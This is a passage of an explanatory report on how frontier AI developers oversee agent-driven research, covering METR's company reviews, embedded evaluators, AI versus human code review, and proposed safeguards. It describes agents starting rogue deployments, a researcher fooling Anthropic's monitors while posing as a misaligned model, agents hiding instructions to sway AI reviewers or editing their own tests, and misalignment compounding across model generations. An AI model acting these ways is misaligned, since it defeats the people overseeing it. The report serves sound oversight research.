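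### Evaluators inside the company

METR's voluntary review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 went much further than a test of a public model. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to some unpublished information, including how staff used them. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

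At Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This reasoning is reassuring only as long as models have to write down their plans.

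METR described the review as a model for periodic assessments of whole companies. It is unclear whether METR has completed a second round covering all four companies. Its November study of research speed covered only Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Anthropic's have started, and on 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that customer data, privileged legal communications and model architecture are generally off limits, though Anthropic may share architectural details when the stakes justify it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic can't veto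 METR's findings but can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. Redactions can still matter a lot, as they did in METR's November study.

Six people can also look at only a small part of what Anthropic does. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If each of them read 100 transcripts a week, they would cover 0.6% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag. They can do more by testing how the company selects transcripts for its own staff to read, but they would still have to leave a lot unchecked.

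OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

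OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it hard to use evidence that only employees know about.

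Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will probably tell evaluators less.

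Evaluators can also have financial reasons to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

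In the White House accord of 29 September, more companies promised outside assessment. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reports that it left questions about funding, access and reporting unanswered.

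| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Who can withhold findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of four developers | The most capable internal models and some unpublished information | METR's June progress report does not give the terms |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with a few exceptions | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but cannot veto publication |
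| Narrow reviews at Anthropic, such as SecureBio's | Specific risks | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff said |
| White House accord | Not settled | Not settled |

### What outsiders get to know

GovAI has recommended that developers report several figures on their monitoring, but the law requires few of them. The table shows what developers must disclose about each part of oversight, what they disclose voluntarily, and what outsiders still don't know.

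| Part of oversight | Legally required | Voluntarily reported | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No figure. California requires a description of how the company manages risk from internal use | OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic's sampling rates are public | The share of OpenAI's total computing that it monitors |
| Catch rates | None | Anthropic's results on constructed transcripts, and OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports | How many constructed attacks make it through the filters and lead to a response |
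| Incidents | Severe incidents, reported to California now and to New York from January 2027. EU rules cover serious incidents with models on the market | Public accounts of many of the 2026 incidents | Confidential reports to states, and incidents the companies haven't found or chosen to disclose |
| Human review | No minimum amount or quality | Anthropic's count of transcripts read each week, and OpenAI's target times for alerts and responses | How often reviewers miss real problems, and how carefully people read agents' code |

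## Could AI systems oversee development in place of people?

Nobody outside the frontier developers knows how carefully their staff read agents' code, but studies of other companies suggest that people read less carefully as the amount of code grows. A company could respond by hiring more reviewers or stop asking people to review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans," which the company StrongDM gives its agents.

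Whether it is sensible for AI systems to replace human overseers depends on what the people were there to do. They can set the direction of research, catch errors, stop agents from taking risky steps alone, and be accountable for the result. An argument for replacing people in one of these roles may not apply to the others.

### The case against routine human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for removing people. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, bases his argument on earlier studies rather than new data.

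He starts from four goals of code review that Microsoft researchers identified: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He claims that agents can serve all four at lower cost. A person usually reads only the lines that changed, while an agent can also read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function involved. It can fix any fault it finds and rerun the tests. It can also write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one. Human review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and changes often wait more than a day for review.

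Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines with an error that shows up only in a full test run or a detailed trace of the data. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass, and reading it properly would take too long. He argues that human review can't scale either, because faster agents lead to either a longer queue or more hurried reviews. He would have an independent agent review most changes, and call in a person only if that agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

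The claim about scale is the best supported, since the studies of reviewers' attention found much the same thing. The claim that human review gives no assurance is much weaker. A reviewer who catches one fault in five still provides some protection, and Monperrus cites no measurement of how many faults people miss in agents' code. His source for saying that these reviews become rubber stamps is a 2015 paper, written before coding agents existed.

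Monperrus's evidence that agents can find defects is also indirect. He cites their progress on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, where they went from solving under 2% of the problems to over 70% in about two years. But fixing a reported bug is different from noticing one that nobody has reported. An agent's explanations pass on knowledge only if people read them. Monperrus gives no separate argument that agents can keep a team aware of its own code, and he accepts that teams may lose useful informal conversations, which he would replace with mentoring and pair programming.

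He would still keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code that needs a legally responsible person, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. At a frontier developer, these exceptions could cover much of the code that matters most, including the code that monitors agents and prepares training data. The last exception is also hard to apply. In the earlier cache example, the agent didn't know that the files changed overnight, so it would have had no reason to ask for help.

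Even this case for removing people is mostly about catching errors. Monperrus expects developers to spend more time specifying what agents should do, so people would still direct the work. He also keeps people in charge of the riskiest changes and accountable for regulated ones.

### The cost of waiting for people

A company might believe that human review catches faults and still drop it because a rival has. Suppose two developers improve their models through repeated rounds of experiments. One finishes a round every 20 days, and the other takes 25 because it waits five days for people to check the work. After a year, the slower company has finished 14.6 rounds. Its rival reached that point after 292 days, about ten weeks earlier. If each round also makes the next one faster, the gap will be larger.

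In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) predicted that competition could push companies to hand most of their software research to agents. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies here too, since a company that resists by itself may only fall behind. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

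This explains why companies may remove people, but a rival's speed doesn't change how many faults an AI reviewer misses, who should choose the goals, or who should answer for the result. It does make all four purposes of oversight harder to serve, but that is at least as strong a reason for rules that bind every developer as for giving up the checks. The example also assumes that the faster company never has to pause. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 after incidents involving its agents.

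In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world needs them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers reach them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is less circular if attackers will get such models anyway, but that is a reason to build defensive models soon and gives little reason to build them without human checks. A model that defends important systems needs extensive access to them, so a hidden flaw in it would be unusually dangerous. Pachocki also wants to keep people involved.

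### When reviewers miss the same faults

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer will miss some faults. His main remedy is to use several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, and merge a change only if they all approve it. This works less well if the agents miss the same faults.

Reviewers can share blind spots just as monitors can. If reviewers A and B each miss 100 of the 1,000 faults in a batch of changes, 10 faults get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 50 do when B misses half of what A missed. Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't show how many faults would get past both.

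In general, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is *m* × *q*, where *m* is A's miss rate and *q* is B's miss rate on the faults that A missed. Better models should reduce *m*, but *q* could rise. If *m* fell from 10% to 5% while *q* rose from 50% to 80%, the share missed by both would fall only from 5% to 4%, even though each reviewer alone missed half as many faults as before.

There is some evidence that AI models make similar mistakes, which could make them less reliable at overseeing one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between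 three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three studies tested models that are now old, and none tested code review.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly tested how well AI models review AI-written work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. A new session of the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then looked for the 150 errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude had missed. The two models therefore tended to miss the same errors, though each found many that the other missed.

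One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. The mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well. On the programs alone, however, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4. The study is also limited because its material was in Korean, and because it used an automatic program to determine which errors each review had found and nobody checked the results by hand.

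Song's results also cast doubt on Monperrus' description of agents' reviews as consistent and deterministic. Claude reviewed the same material in three rounds and found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

Starting a new session may not be enough to make a reviewer independent. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, which suggests a fresh session should help. In Song's data, however, a fresh session improved the overall score by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

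A second model can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 problems and review each other's work. The reviewer could replace the program but couldn't run it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
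| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had worked. It might have broken far fewer if it had been limited to commenting, or if it had been able to run the code. Still, the result shows that a model isn't qualified to overrule a stronger one just because it comes from a different company.

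Requiring every reviewer to approve means that more sound changes are blocked. If five reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound changes, and do so independently, together they will block about 23%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make models more likely to report faults in correct code. Someone would then have to sort through the objections, and if a person did this, the bottleneck would return.

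### When is a person worth adding?

A different model is probably enough to catch ordinary slips and well-known types of bug. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026), Claude caught five textbook bugs in every attempt, even though Claude had written the code.

Zietsman, an independent researcher, then tried bugs that break the rules of a particular profession. Four AI tools, built on models from three families, each reviewed every program five times. One program broke a medical rule that certain codes for the cause of an injury can't serve as the main diagnosis, and none of the 20 reviews caught it. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but Claude described the wrong figures as the official ones every time. The experiments were small, and Zietsman chose bugs he expected to be difficult,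 but the results show how a team of models could agree on something false.

A medical coder would probably have caught the first of these bugs, but a good programmer with no medical knowledge probably wouldn't have. So a person adds the most independence when she has information the models lack, such as a professional rule or something another team told her. She adds very little if she only checks that the code matches the agent's explanation, or asks another copy of the model to assess the code.

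Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 90% of 1,000 faults, but 50 faults get past both. A third model with similar blind spots might catch 10% of those 50, or 5 faults. A tired person who catches only 30% of them would find 15, three times as many as the third model, even though her catch rate is far below the first two reviewers' 90%.

But finding those 15 faults might take her almost 1,700 hours. If one change in ten contains a fault, the 1,000 faults are spread over 10,000 changes, and she would spend ten minutes reading each change. That works out to about 110 hours for each fault she caught, which is far too long for a broken export button but may be worthwhile for a flaw in the code that controls access to model weights. On these numbers, Monperrus is right about most changes, and a company should save its reviewers for the few where a missed fault would do serious harm.

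The calculation changes if an agent plants a fault on purpose. Monperrus acknowledges that an outside attacker can hide instructions in code that persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, and that no known defence fully prevents this. At a frontier developer, the attacker could be the agent that wrote the code, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, which pushes *q* towards 100%. People can be fooled too, but usually by different tricks. This difference is the best argument for a human check on risky steps, and it holds even if people are no better than models at finding bugs.

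### Control without reading every line

People can also control software without reading its code, by specifying what it must do, approving a plan, choosing the tests and judging the results. Zietsman suggests writing specifications as tests that a computer can run, and using AI reviewers only for problems those tests can't catch. A test's result doesn't depend on what the model knows about aviation or medicine, but someone has to know the rule to write the test.

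*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how a woman with no formal training in software used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. Unable to review the code herself, she described each feature and approved the agent's approach before it started. The change then had to pass tests and a review by a separate agent, and she tried it on a private version of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to the live data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, and no model saw the others' answers.

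Compilers are a historical precedent for this. After FORTRAN appeared in the 1950s, compilers translated people's programs into machine instructions, and checking every instruction became less practical. Programmers came to rely on mathematical proofs, standard tests and comparisons between compilers. People might reasonably ask why agents' code should be any different.

Ferris and Bonilla give several reasons. An agent has to work out what an incomplete request means, while a compiler starts from a precise program and only has to preserve its meaning. An agent acts in an environment that changes as it works, so the same request can have different effects on different days. It may also modify the tests meant to check it. And many agents are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily inspect them. A developer can write a standard test for a compiler because there is a correct translation to compare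 against, but a request like "make training faster" has no single correct translation.

The operator's method worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. Her worst failures involved things she could learn about only from other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another monitor misclassified long jobs as failures and kept trying to repair them, which disrupted the platform.

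One report's pass rate counted only the checks that had returned a result. Suppose there are 100 checks, 10 have stopped running, and 88 of the other 90 pass. The report would show 98%, although the company has passing results for only 88 of its 100 checks.

The operator learned to test her checks by recreating a fault and confirming that the matching check failed. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with published security and health-privacy standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That coverage is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure or had fewer bugs than usual. This is also a single case, and the operator designed the system herself and supplied much of the evidence.

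The results of a lot of frontier development work are hard to check. A researcher can find out whether a training program got faster by timing it, but an afternoon of trying out a model won't show her whether it has hidden goals. A bad method can also produce a correct result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the group, and the answer passed the check because that fly happened to be typical. The scientists found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked. Judging outcomes is therefore a good way to catch errors in ordinary engineering, but it is much less reliable in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

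### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults, whereas a fault that gets through review in ordinary software does its damage in one product. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also says that well-aligned models might instead find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop. It admits that developers might be unable to build the tools they would need to determine which is happening.

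A simple calculation shows when flaws would compound across generations. Suppose a fraction *x* of a model's actions are misaligned. Building the next model multiplies this fraction by *g*, and checks during development then remove a share *c* of the result, so the successor's fraction is *g*(1 − *c*)*x*. If *g* is 2, the fraction grows whenever the checks remove less than half of it. Starting from 0.1% of actions, misalignment would rise to about 0.6% after ten generations if the checks remove 40% each time, and fall to about 0.01% if they remove 60%.

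Nobody has measured *g*, and it could be below 1 if models become good at aligning their successors. A modest difference in the checks can decide whether a flaw dies out or spreads. This makes it more important to catch errors, but it doesn't by itself favour people over AI reviewers, which would help just as much if they raised *c*. It does favour people if the AI reviewers descend from the same models as the agents, because the reviewers may then inherit the flaw they are supposed to catch, and *c* would fall as the flaw spread.

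Pachocki is concerned that developers may lose the ability to monitor their models. He says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, so they have to watch what the model does. OpenAI mainly does this by monitoring the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. He expects progress in AI to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", and thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

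Putting people back into routine code review would do little about this, because they can't read enough code to replace a failing monitor. But they can refuse to train or release a stronger model until the monitoring improves. Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards for continued development. His warning therefore supports human control over the direction of research and its riskiest steps. It is somewhat more credible because he is arguing for limits on his own company, although OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

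### Understanding and responsibility

People who stop reading code may lose the ability to step in when something goes wrong. Ferris and Bonilla cite an early study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend their work without the agents, most of the advantage disappeared.

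An engineer doesn't need to understand every line of a large system, and few ever have. But someone who approves a risky step has to understand it well enough to know when to refuse. If she relies on the agent to explain it, her approval loses most of the independence that made it useful. When people lose this understanding, they therefore have less control over risky steps and are less able to catch errors. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would at least show a company how much its engineers still understand.

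Responsibility is a separate reason to keep people involved. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who wanted agents' changes to state clearly who owns them. They also said they put more weight on their own reasoning about a change than on tests or explanations, though people don't always review code the way they say they do.

Monperrus recognises that automated approval can leave nobody accountable when a change causes harm, but argues that ethical questions should be settled in the requirements and in monitoring after release, not in code review. He is probably right about that. An executive can be responsible for a system without having read its code, just as the head of an airline is responsible for aircraft she couldn't repair. But accountability does require a named person with the power to refuse and enough reliable information to use that power.

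### Oversight in name only

Naming a person can make matters worse if she has no real control. Passi and Singh argue that adding a human to the loop often gives only the appearance of supervision. Their study for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for a failure she could not have prevented.

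In their account, effective oversight requires a person to know what the system can do and how it tends to fail, see what it is doing, including the steps along the way, control what it may access and do, and be able to intervene in time. They found that agent builders tend to provide the means to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and visibility a person needs to decide when to press it.

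More information doesn't necessarily make oversight easier. In one case, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person given the full log might still not know which parts to check.

The OpenAI staff who let the cybersecurity evaluation continue in June 2026 were in a similar position. They could have stopped it, but they didn't know everything that other teams knew.

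Monperrus agrees with Passi and Singh that human approval can provide false assurance. He would therefore remove people from most changes, while Passi and Singh would redesign the system around the person overseeing it. Under their proposal, builders would let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it, and would show the warning signs that matter for the task instead of a complete log. Organisations that use agents would decide in advance who can halt a run, revoke an agent's access or demand that work be redone, and would give those people the time and training to do it.

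The redesign is the better response where the person's role is to control risky steps or take responsibility, because removing her would leave both jobs undone. It is less convincing for routine bugs. Passi and Singh say that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes, but people fail too, and their paper doesn't compare human overseers with AI ones. If an AI reviewer catches more ordinary bugs than a well-supported person would, a company could reasonably assign her to other work. Redesign also means adding friction, which a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to do.

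### A proposed minimum

In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They left open what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government. They recommend four safeguards:

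1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and establish that they are safe, even when agents do most of the work.
2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
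4. They should have security strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software, including model weights.

Under these safeguards, agents could do nearly all routine code review. People would have to understand the parts that safety depends on, and they couldn't rely on AI systems to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The first two safeguards help people catch errors and control risky steps. None of the four specifies who would be accountable inside the company, which is a significant omission because developers' public documents often don't specify this either.

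The third and fourth safeguards should be in place before agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues think agents may never be able to do this.

The first two have an earlier deadline, which is when agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If agents multiply output by *m*, giving them up reduces output by a fraction 1 − 1/*m*, which is more than half when *m* is above 2. Laying off half the staff would probably reduce output by about half, or by less if the agents could cover for some of them. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, which would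 put the company past this point. The staff's own estimate of a fourfold increase would put it well past.

Clymer and colleagues intended their non-binding thresholds to help researchers and policymakers agree on goals. But if that estimate is right, Anthropic's staff should already thoroughly understand the safety-critical work that agents do for them. Outsiders have no published figures for checking whether they do.
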